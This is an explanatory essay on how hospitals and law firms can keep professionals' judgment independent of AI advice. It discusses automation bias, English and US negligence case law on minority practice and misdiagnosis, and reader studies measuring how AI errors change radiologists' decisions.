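# Keeping Professional Judgment Independent When Working With AI: Workflow and Legal Designs

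## Independent judgment, AI advice and the law of negligence

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals increasingly decide cases with AI output in front of them, such as a mark on an X-ray, a risk score, a recommended dose or a draft contract. In most of these settings a human still makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The usual justification is that the professional can catch the system's errors, which works only if the professional's judgment is in some real sense separate from the system's. Hospitals, regulators and legal scholars have proposed several ways to keep it separate. The professional can decide before seeing the AI output, or the AI can act as a separate second reader of the same case. Employers and legislators can record and protect decisions that depart from the AI output. Device labels can specify the order of work, professional rules can require verification,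 and departments can schedule regular practice without AI.

Each proposal is designed partly to address people's reliance on advice they have already seen. It must also be workable under negligence law, which determines who pays when a professional's mistake injures someone.

### Two senses of independence

"Independent judgment" can mean an independent view or an independent decision. A professional's view is independent if they formed it without having seen the AI output. Their final decision is independent if they are free to decide against that output, which depends on how difficult or risky it is for them to disagree.

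A workflow can secure either one without the other. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. To override the flag, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy. If the tool is right, the patient comes to harm.

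Suppose the clinic's software withholds the flag until the doctor has entered an assessment, but the clinic requires a department head's signature for every override. The doctor's independent view is on record, but the doctor has strong reasons to abandon it. Now suppose the flag appears as soon as the image opens, and the doctor can dismiss it with one click and no explanation. The doctor can decide freely, but nobody, including the doctor, can say what the doctor would have concluded about the nodule without the flag.

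European law mostly protects a professional's freedom to make the final decision. Under the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output (European Commission, *Article 14*). The rule does not require a doctor to form a view first, and it does not yet bind most medical AI. After an amendment in July 2026, the high-risk duties will not apply to AI built into medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Sánchez also points out that a doctor can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. He considers it better for clinicians to form hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one item of evidence and check any disagreement, which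 requires independence both in forming a view and in making the decision.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough independent checking. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls its two forms omission and commission. In an error of omission, a professional misses a problem because no alert appeared. In an error of commission, the professional abandons a correct view in favor of wrong advice. Suppose a lawyer's software marks five clauses in a contract as risky. She makes an error of omission if she skims the rest and overlooks a sixth risky clause. If she had rightly thought one of the five harmless but rewrites it because the software marked it, she makes an error of commission.

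*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes anchoring as over-reliance on the first piece of information a person receives when making a decision. It does not require trust in the source, and even an irrelevant number can move an estimate. Suppose the same lawyer would have valued a claim at £80,000 on her own. The software suggests £40,000. She thinks that is far too low, works through the file carefully and arrives at £55,000. Although she checked and rejected the advice, it still lowered her valuation by £25,000.

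A rule requiring professionals to check harder is aimed at automation bias and probably does less about anchoring, since the checking starts from the AI's answer. Withholding the AI output until the professional has recorded a decision (an unaided first read) keeps the output from anchoring that decision. It does not stop the professional from switching from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output. A first opinion can also become an anchor. Sánchez lists this among the proposed but untested explanations for why doctors who could consult a language model in one trial diagnosed less well than the model did alone.

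Neither tendency is simply a personal failing. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the European rule, argues that the design of a system and the context of its use are among the causes of automation bias, and that the Act doesn't deal with them adequately. Article 14 calls for overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but awareness gives little protection to someone who has forty scans to read in a morning.

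### What a negligence claim has to prove

Negligence is the part of civil law under which a person harmed by someone else's carelessness can claim compensation. The claimant has to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. Between a doctor and a patient, or a lawyer and a client, this is rarely in dispute.
- **Breach.** The defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, meaning the conduct the law requires of a reasonable professional.
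- **Causation.** The breach caused the harm. In England the claimant must show this on the balance of probabilities, that is, as more likely than not.
- **Damage.** The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as an injury.

Most of the argument in an AI case is likely to concern breach and causation. Judges rely on expert witnesses, usually from the same profession, to establish what a reasonable practitioner would have done, such as how a careful radiologist would have read a scan. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, published a statement on how existing English law applies to harm caused by AI. A commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), reports the taskforce's position that courts will need such evidence and will treat reasonable care as specific to the profession, the task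 and the situation. According to the commentary, the existing Bolam and Bolitho tests are likely to stay central in clinical cases. Under these tests, courts consider whether a responsible body of professional opinion supports the conduct and whether that opinion is logically defensible.

The statement also covers other professions. Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports that the statement's examples of carelessness include failing to check output for errors and failing to explain to clients how AI was being used. The statement does not bind any court, but it carries weight because, according to the taskforce, English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

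NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, reported that 99.8% of clinical cases did not go to trial in 2024/25. According to its *Our current publications*, a record 84% of clinical claims ended without formal legal proceedings in 2025/26. Most claims settle or are dropped, and Local Government Lawyer reported that only around half of the clinical claims closed in 2023/24 ended with compensation.

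This means the first people to judge a workflow will usually be claims handlers, solicitors and the experts they instruct, working from the file. They still reason from what a court would probably do, but claims that settle produce no judgments, and the courts have given little guidance on AI. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Nearly everything lawyers now write about AI and professional negligence is therefore prediction from general principles.

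### AI right or wrong, followed or rejected

The best-known of these predictions comes from three American legal scholars, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They considered eight scenarios in which a doctor receives a treatment recommendation from an AI system. The scenarios differ in whether the AI recommended the usual treatment or an unusual one, whether the recommendation was right for that patient, and whether the doctor followed it.

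| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Patient does well. No damage, so no claim. | Patient comes to harm. Doctor liable if the AI had recommended the usual treatment, probably not if it had recommended an unusual one. |
| **AI is wrong** | Patient comes to harm. Doctor probably not liable if the AI had recommended the usual treatment, liable if it had recommended an unusual one. | Patient does well. No damage, so no claim. |

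Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer who needs a chemotherapy drug. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, later put a version to members of the public in which the usual dose is 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual one is 4,500 mg. If the AI correctly recommends 4,500 mg, a doctor who gives 900 mg has failed the patient but is probably safe from liability, because that dose is standard care. If the AI wrongly recommends 4,500 mg, a doctor who follows it has overdosed the patient and departed from standard care, and the AI's advice is no defence. If the AI recommends 900 mg, a doctor who gives that dose is probably safe from liability even when it fails, while one who gives 4,500 mg with a bad result is exposed.

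In every case where the patient is harmed, the doctor who gave 900 mg is protected from liability and the doctor who gave 4,500 mg is not. This is true regardless of whether the AI was right or whether the doctor followed its advice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor believes the AI is 80% likely to be right about the high dose. The usual dose would then harm eight patients in ten without making the doctor liable for any of them, while the high dose would harm two in ten and the doctor could be liable for both. The doctor's interest therefore conflicts with the patient's. The three scholars drew the same conclusion in a passage Ridley quotes in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They said the legally safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool", and warned that doctors may therefore reject better advice, sometimes to the patient's detriment.

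Another awkward feature of the table is that lawyers see only the overrides that went wrong. A doctor who correctly overrides a bad recommendation prevents the damage, so no claim arises and no court credits the override.

On this account, the law encourages professionals to follow usual practice, and it favors following AI advice only when that advice matches usual practice. The two may match often, since a system that performs well will frequently recommend what a competent doctor would have done anyway. They would match more often if following AI became the usual practice in some field. A doctor who overrode the AI would then be departing from custom, and the rule that now discourages doctors from relying on unusual AI advice would start to discourage them from exercising independent judgment.

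Jurors may already give some weight to AI advice when judging whether a physician acted reasonably. Tobia and colleagues gave a sample of US adults one of four versions of the chemotherapy story, all ending in harm, and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, the extent to which a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. After exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks, 1,356 people remained. Accepting a recommendation of standard care scored highest, at 5.77, and rejecting one scored lowest, at 3.87. When the AI recommends the unusual dose, the 2019 analysis implies that a doctor who refuses it and gives standard care should be safer from liability than one who accepts it. Participants instead rated accepting the unusual dose slightly higher (5.09) than refusing it (4.55).

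*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a later replication with US laypeople and German physicians, found no meaningful difference in legal protection between accepting and refusing unusual advice in either group. Participants answered a questionnaire without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a jury, and most claims never reach a jury. The studies are still a reason to doubt that a doctor who overrides the AI in favour of standard care is as safe from liability in practice as the table suggests.

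### Four questions for any workflow

The 2019 scheme deals with a single decision by one doctor. A hospital or law firm choosing a workflow also has to consider how the work around each decision is organized, and four questions follow from the elements of negligence.

A claimant can attack the workflow itself, including the choice of tool, the training and the order in which staff saw things, as well as the final decision. Clyde & Co warn that a professional who does not understand the tool well enough will struggle to show reasonable care. Declining to use AI also carries a risk. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who declines to use a system that is effective at finding tumours, and who may face criticism if that refusal does not withstand logical analysis. A department that delays or limits the AI output therefore needs a reason, and preferably an expert who would defend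 it.

With so few trials, the written record may be most of the evidence in a case. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult chatbots to note why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence AI in patient care* (2026) asks doctors to document any AI use that influences a clinical decision, and to record their reasoning when not following a recommendation has significant implications for care. If only doctors who disagree have to explain why, agreeing becomes quicker. A good record can also hurt the person who made it, for example by proving that they had the right answer and then abandoned it.

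To prove causation, the claimant must show that a workflow designed with reasonable care would probably have avoided the harm. Clyde & Co expect this to be difficult where nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated if used properly. An unaided first read, recorded before the AI output appears, supplies part of the missing evidence. If the radiologist recorded the tumour in that read and dropped it after seeing the output, the output very likely caused the miss. If the radiologist missed the tumour in the unaided read too, hiding the output for longer would not have helped.

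An AI system has no legal personality, so liability must fall on a person or an organisation. Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, including negligent use of AI. An NHS trust also owes patients a non-delegable duty, which it cannot pass to anyone else, and is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It may later recover money from the developer through an indemnity in the purchase contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

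A patient has the hardest case when the clinician relied reasonably on an AI tool that was wrong. The clinician will argue that there was no breach, which leaves the patient to claim against the maker, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is hard to apply to pure software. Clyde & Co think a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product under the Act, while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission plans to review the definition of a product. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, reported in June 2026 that NHS Resolution was drafting its own guidance on AI liability.

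## When courts accept a practice that most of the profession does not follow

In Price and colleagues' chemotherapy example, every oncologist recognises the one usual dose. Many professional questions have no such answer, and a department that requires an unaided first read may be doing something most of its peers do not. English and American courts were ruling on minority practices long before AI. Their leading cases concern electric shocks, tourniquets, cervical smears and tugboats, so lawyers will have to argue about AI by analogy. On the whole, judges have been lenient with professionals who chose an unusual method for good reasons, and noticeably less lenient with those who misread the evidence.

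### Bolam and Bolitho

The English rule comes from the case of John Bolam, a psychiatric patient who fractured his hip during electroconvulsive therapy. According to PolyU's case summary, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee 1957*, his lawyers complained that the doctor gave him no relaxant drug, did not restrain him properly without one and did not warn him of the risk. MDDUS reports in *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* that several experts described significant medical opposition to both relaxants and restraints, and that many doctors at the time thought restraints could make a fracture more likely. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

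The responsible body can be very small. In *Defreitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that eleven surgeons out of perhaps a thousand could be enough.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited the rule. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup when he twice had difficulty breathing. No doctor came, and he later suffered respiratory failure, a cardiac arrest and catastrophic brain damage. The parties still disputed what the doctor should have done if she had come. She said she would not have put a breathing tube down his throat, and the defence called experts who supported her.

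In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no "logical basis". Where a decision involves risks and benefits, the experts must have compared them and reached "a defensible conclusion". According to *Clinical Negligence*, by the law firm Timms, he found the defence experts' opinion logical, and the doctor won, as she had at trial and in the Court of Appeal. He expected such rejections to be rare. isurv's page on the case quotes his sentence on the weight of distinguished experts' views, which begins "In the vast majority of cases".

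One of his examples of a practice that had failed came from conveyancing. Solicitors in Hong Kong routinely handed over a client's money in exchange for the other side's promise to send the title documents later. In one transaction, the other side's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held the client's solicitors negligent, even though other solicitors generally did the same, because they could easily have avoided an obvious risk.

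In England, a hospital or law firm defending an unusual workflow needs experts who can explain its drawbacks, what it prevents and why the trade-off is sensible, much more than it needs a large number of experts who agree.

### Misreading a slide or a scan

Bolam was about a choice between ways of treating a patient. Reading an image is different, because the tumour is either there or not.

In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal considered four cervical smears, taken from three women between 1989 and 1992, that screeners had reported as negative. Each woman developed invasive cancer and had a hysterectomy. Five distinguished pathologists gave evidence and disagreed about whether a competent screener could have made these reports. The health authority lost, although on a simple reading of *Bolam* that disagreement should have been enough for it to win.

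The judges divided the problem into three questions:

1. What was on the slide?
2. Could a screener taking reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

The judge decides what was on the slide as a question of fact, even if eminent experts disagree, and the Bolam test does not apply. Professional opinion is relevant to what a careful screener would have noticed and how a competent one would have responded, but under Bolitho it must withstand logical analysis.

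Mrs Penney's slide was hard to interpret, even for a consultant, and this counted against the screener. The experts had all accepted that screeners should pass a slide on unless they were absolutely confident it was normal, and nobody could explain how a screener might have told these odd-looking cells from precancerous ones. The trial judge found it illogical for the defence experts to endorse that rule and still excuse the screener.

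The health authority argued that screeners would start referring everything and overload the programme. The Department of Health supported the appeal because it feared unattainable standards of accuracy, Dyer (1999) reported in *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal*. The Court of Appeal was not persuaded, because a false negative can kill, while a false positive usually causes the woman some anxiety and a repeat smear. But it accepted that a mistake is not necessarily negligent. National standards published in 1996 tolerated screeners missing 5–15% of abnormal smears.

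The same case shows that a second reader's agreement may not settle a claim. A Birmingham laboratory had reviewed Mrs Cannon's slide in 1996 and also reported it as negative. The trial judge gave this little weight because he had no evidence of how the laboratory had done the review and suspected it was only a rapid rescreening. If an AI system missed the same abnormality as a radiologist, its agreement would be open to the same objection unless someone could show how well it performed on such images.

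Mr Justice Kerr went further in *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017). According to the barristers' chambers 12KBW (2017), a pathologist examined a biopsy from a wound on a man's foot and mistook a melanoma for a harmless ulcer. The hospital called an expert who thought a careful pathologist could easily have made the same mistake, and argued that under Bolam his opinion was enough to clear her. Kerr reasoned that two doctors who prefer different treatments may both be reasonable, but two experts who disagree about whether a misreading was negligent "cannot both be right". He would have preferred to drop Bolam from such "pure diagnosis" cases, but *Penney* bound him. He therefore used Bolitho to examine the defence expert's reasoning, rejected it and found the pathologist negligent. The patient gained little, because the cancer had probably spread before the biopsy.

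A radiologist can be wrong without being negligent. In *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), the High Court considered a radiologist's report on a CT scan, which described a mass in a woman's abdomen as most likely an omental infarction, an area of dead fatty tissue. The judge concluded with hindsight that it had probably been an infection, but he did not find the radiologist negligent, who had identified features that supported his diagnosis and had stated his level of confidence. It helped the defence that its expert saw three or four of these infarctions a year, while the claimant's expert had seen three in his career and had put the mass in the wrong place.

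Counsel in *Brady* disagreed about whether Bolam applied to diagnosis at all. The judge separated reading the scan from deciding what to do next. He decided for himself what the scan showed, and used Bolitho to judge whether misreading it was negligent. He treated whether to list other possible diagnoses or recommend more tests as ordinary Bolam questions. The surgeon also avoided liability for not ordering a biopsy. As Quarterly Medical Law Review's commentary (2020) notes, it was reasonable for the surgeon to get a second opinion from another hospital. According to the commentary, the judgment shows some of the unease that Mr Justice Kerr had expressed about Bolam.

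A similar argument arose in Ireland after a Supreme Court judgment on cervical screening. A leading obstetrician told Medical Independent (2020) that screeners must now have "absolute certainty in the adequacy of the smear". The court also held the health service primarily liable for any negligence by the outside laboratories that read its smears, which is relevant to hospitals considering buying AI readings from a contractor.

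### Minority practice in American courts

American states protect minority practices to different degrees, and Pennsylvania considers how many practitioners support the method. In 1979 the surgeon John Chidester used a tourniquet while operating on Billy Jones's leg in Pennsylvania, and Jones had nerve damage afterward. The trial judge told the jury that a surgeon could rely on a method with "reputable and respected" supporters, and the jury found for Chidester. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial because the method also needed the support of a "considerable number" of respected practitioners. The court refused to give a figure but held that a "small minority" is too few.

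A defendant who proves that there are two schools of thought has a complete defence. The defendant bears the burden of proof, but one expert can get the issue before the jury by giving factual reasons for believing that many colleagues agree. One judge pointed out in a separate opinion that a doctor's private conviction is not a school of thought, so a professional who overrides AI output on instinct might not be able to use this defence.

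Courts in Arizona, Florida and Washington had used a "respectable minority" test, which has no minimum size. The Texas Supreme Court rejected both approaches in *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), a case about a surgeon who treated emphysema by removing a small sensory organ from the patient's neck. He had performed the operation at least 1,200 times by 1966, while other doctors had tried it and given it up. The court worried that counting supporters would suggest to jurors that "a poll of the medical profession" sets the standard. In Texas, the patient must prove that a reasonable and prudent doctor would not have used the treatment in the same circumstances. *Panacea or Pandora's Box*, a law journal note on the Pennsylvania case, treats these as the three prevailing tests.

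All of them arose from disputes about treatment. In *D'Angelis v. Zakuto* (1989), the Pennsylvania Superior Court was reluctant to extend the two-schools rule to a missed diagnosis. A two-year-old boy had died after his doctor treated him for a respiratory infection, and the autopsy found pneumonia. Two experts supported the doctor, and the trial judge gave the jury a two-schools instruction without further explanation. The Superior Court ordered a new trial because the dispute was over whether the doctor should have recognised pneumonia or ordered an X-ray, and the instruction might have led jurors to clear him merely because two experts approved of his care. This is close to the English position in *Penney* and *Muller*.

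### When usual practice is no defence

Following common practice does not always protect a defendant from liability. In March 1928, two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so both missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one tug company supplied radios to its crews, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the Second Circuit still held the tugs liable, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

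American courts traditionally exempted doctors from this principle. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) explains that, in the conventional view, only professionals had the privilege of setting their own legal standard through custom. The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), decided by the Supreme Court of Washington. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her ophthalmologists had not measured her eye pressure in time, because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40. The court held them negligent as a matter of law, although they had done what their profession expected. It stressed that the test was inexpensive and harmless and involved no judgment. Justice Utter agreed with the result, but in a separate opinion he expressed discomfort about attaching moral blame to doctors who had taken all the usual precautions.

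Few courts followed *Helling*, but the exemption for doctors has since weakened. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many judges rely on, completed its first full restatement of medical malpractice. Section 5 defines reasonable care as conduct that medical peers regard as competent, whereas earlier restatements looked to what doctors customarily do. Peters calls this a fundamental shift. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, juries can sometimes override custom that falls short of contemporary standards. States may adopt the restatement at different times or only in part, and many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice.

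The new wording could help a department with an unusual workflow, such as an unaided first read. Section 5 appears to require only that other radiologists regard the practice as competent, and they may do so even if they have never tried it.

Under section 5O of the New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002, members of any profession are not liable if they acted in a way "widely accepted in Australia by peer professional opinion as competent professional practice", unless the court considers that opinion irrational. Conflicting opinions can each be widely accepted. Eleven surgeons in a thousand would probably not amount to wide acceptance, so the statute protects small minorities less than Bolam does. It may give more protection to someone who misread a scan, because the state's Court of Appeal held in *Dean v Pope* (2022) that the defendant does not have to prove an established practice.

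### A dismissed flag that proves to be cancer

Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray of a 58-year-old smoker at a hospital that requires a first read without AI. She records the lungs as clear. The AI then marks a faint shadow near the top of the right lung. She looks again, decides that the shadow is a rib crossing a blood vessel, notes this and reports the film as normal. Fourteen months later, the patient has lung cancer in that spot.

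The patient's lawyers could attack the hospital for making the radiologist read the film before seeing the AI output. In England this claim would probably fail. The hospital's experts could give a logical reason for the practice, as Bolitho requires: the AI output appeared moments after the first read, so the patient lost almost nothing by the delay, and the radiologist formed a view that the AI had not influenced. The patient would also have trouble proving causation, since the radiologist did see the flag and consider it. The hospital is more vulnerable if it then allowed one person to dismiss a possible cancer without a second look, because its experts would have to explain why that was sensible.

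The dismissal itself is harder to defend. Without AI, the radiologist could have argued that a careful reader might overlook so faint a shadow. She can hardly argue that once the software has flagged it, so she has to show that a competent radiologist could have looked straight at the shadow and called it normal. In this respect, she is in a worse legal position than if she had missed the cancer without AI.

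The radiologist's lawyers would rely on *Brady*, because she examined the shadow, had an anatomical explanation for it and wrote the explanation down. The patient's lawyers would rely on *Penney* and argue that she could not have been confident about a shadow that a CT scan would have clarified. *Penney* would not automatically apply to her, because the "absolute confidence" test came from the experts' account of a screener's job, which was to observe and refer, whereas a radiologist's job is to diagnose. Her case would be much closer to *Penney* if the hospital had a written rule that doubtful flags go for CT and she had not followed it.

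The tool's error rate matters too, though perhaps less than the radiologist would hope. Suppose it has a false discovery rate of 95%, so that only five flags in a hundred mark a real cancer. She could reasonably expect any particular flag to be wrong. But scanning all hundred patients would find five cancers and give the other 95 patients unnecessary CTs, and Bolitho requires her experts to have weighed those consequences. Competent radiologists could reasonably disagree about whether the scans would be worthwhile. If half the flags were right, it is hard to imagine an expert defending her decision not to order a scan unless the reason was very clear from the film itself.

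The patient might also try to avoid Bolam by arguing that someone should have told him about the flag. English doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives, and the courts decide what is material. 12KBW describes a 2017 case, *Webster v Burton Hospitals*, in which an obstetrician should have told a mother about recent and incomplete research on the risks of delaying labour. Had she known, she would have asked for an early induction, and her son would have avoided a brain injury. A flag that the radiologist could not confidently explain might count as the same kind of information. The argument is untested and would be weak if the radiologist had a good explanation for the shadow.

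Causation could still limit the claim, however he argues it. If the cancer had already spread when she read the film, he could prove negligence but recover very little, as in Muller.

In Pennsylvania the hospital would have to show that a considerable number of respected radiologists read the scan before looking at the AI output. It would also have to persuade the judge that a defence designed for treatments covers the order in which radiologists work. In Texas the patient would have to prove that no reasonable and prudent practitioner would have worked in that order. In both states the jury would probably decide whether the radiologist used ordinary care in dismissing the AI's flag, and experiments with mock jurors give the radiologist some reason to worry about how jurors would judge that decision.

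### What changes as AI becomes normal and more accurate

Professionals who refuse to use AI at all are the most exposed to liability. In *The T.J. Hooper*, one company's use of radios was enough to establish what the others could have done. The radiologist in the UK taskforce's example, who declines to use an effective tumour-finding system, is in a similar position to the companies without radios.

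Reading the scan before seeing the AI output is much safer, because the radiologist still gets that output and the patient still benefits from any improvement in the software, a few moments later. If AI-first reading becomes more common, radiologists in Pennsylvania who read first could shrink to a "small minority" and lose the two-schools defence. The change would matter less in England, where a handful of experts with good reasons may be enough to defend the practice.

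Legal protection for doctors who override the software shrinks mainly as the software becomes more accurate. As the false discovery rate falls, an expert witness can say less in defense of a doctor who dismissed a flag without further tests. Justice Utter, in *Helling*, would have imposed a duty beyond custom where a simple, harmless test gives definitive results and early detection can stop an otherwise irreversible disease. Running software over an existing X-ray is cheap and harmless, but a flag that is usually wrong is not definitive, and following it up may mean radiation or a biopsy. A tool whose flags were nearly always right would be much closer to the kind of test he described. An American jury applying the new restatement could then find an override negligent even if most doctors would have made it.

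Very accurate AI could eventually undermine the workflow as well. An unaided first read makes sense only if the professional's view adds something to the final decision. If AI in a hospital's field regularly did better alone than doctors using it, as in the trial Sánchez cites, the hospital's experts would struggle to explain why the doctor should make the final decision. One trial is not enough to show that a practice is illogical, particularly when the trial studied a different kind of work.

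Courts judge professionals by what was reasonable at the time, and the Court of Appeal in *Penney* endorsed a standard that ignored later advances in screening. Lawyers will therefore argue about how accurate the tool was when the radiologist dismissed the flag, possibly many years before the trial. The *Penney* smears were between six and ten years old when the trial began. No screener gave evidence, and the court had almost no evidence of how the hospital had trained them. The trial judge did have an official report on a badly managed laboratory, which he treated as relevant background, and he said that evidence of a well-run laboratory would have been just as admissible. A hospital that wants to defend a 2026 override in 2035 will need to have kept the software version, its error rates on local patients and the instructions its radiologists were working under.

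## Measuring how far AI output sways the professional

A hospital can know its software's error rate and still not know what its radiologists do when the software is wrong. The radiologists may not know either. Pesapane calls automation bias "invisible from the inside" in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* The hospital can find out only by having the same radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, then comparing their answers.

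### How to run a test

The cases come from the archive, so that the right answer is already known from a biopsy or years of follow-up. Each reader sees every case twice, at least four to six weeks apart, to allow time to forget the images. Half the readers should start with the AI and half without it. Otherwise the tester may mistake another change between the two sessions, such as practice or boredom, for an effect of the AI.

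The test must include some wrong AI outputs, and the tester can either invent the errors or collect real ones. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) invented them in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with sham results, of which eight were false alarms and four were misses. Inventing errors lets the tester control their number and kind, but invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Real errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where people also struggle without AI, so the tester needs unaided readings of those cases for comparison.

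Study participants should not know how many of the AI's outputs are wrong, and they should see the output as they would in the clinic. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy fell when they saw a heatmap and recovered when they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The order of reading may matter less, since AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports similar error rates whether the wrong output came first (36.1%) or second (33.9%).

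The tester then counts two kinds of change. A harmful switch goes from a right answer to a wrong one, and a helpful switch goes the other way. Each needs its own denominator, as in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a study of AI advice outside medicine:

- harmful switch rate = harmful switches ÷ cases the reader first got right
- helpful switch rate = helpful switches ÷ cases the reader first got wrong

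Without separate denominators, an excellent reader would look stubborn, because someone who is nearly always right has few mistakes to correct.

People also change their answers for no particular reason when they see an image again weeks later. A careful tester would measure how often this happens by having some readers do both sessions without AI. Asking people why they switched also helps. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some trainees who changed their rating of a mammogram said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than themselves. Hospitals want the first kind of change, because those trainees had looked at the image again.

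### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 cases, raised a false alarm in another 14, and been right about the other 32 (26 cancers and six healthy women).

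On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone and five or six with the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports this drop of 32 percentage points as a 32 percent difference. That understates the effect, because with the AI the readers missed almost half of the cancers they could find alone.

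Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze paused slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. That change is small compared with the large drop in cancers found, so I would not attribute the whole drop to less searching. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Surprisingly, in cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of these cases against 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman in whom six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious. The AI then put three marks on her mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers still marked anything, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

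The order of the sessions could also explain both results, because all ten readers did the unaided session first. If they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second session, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women even without the AI. Their eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which counts against this explanation. Still, the study would have been stronger if half the readers had started with the AI.

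The same viewing habits can also help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient as long as the AI marks the right place, but a tumour it misses is in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

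### When the AI raises a false alarm or gives the wrong category

The earlier benchmark is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

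RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right mammogram category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, though the last group had only five members.

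These numbers don't measure the share of radiologists whom the AI misled, though they are often read that way. Every radiologist saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated those 12 cases without one. Some of the 12 may have been hard to rate even without the AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. The tool itself had produced a false alarm on half the scans. Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of the falsely flagged spots. With it, they were certain in seven. They also recommended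 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms with the AI, up from nine without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

However, the AI also helped the inexperienced readers find every real aneurysm, compared with 69% when they worked alone. A hospital that looked only at the false alarms would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the tool was bad for its trainees.

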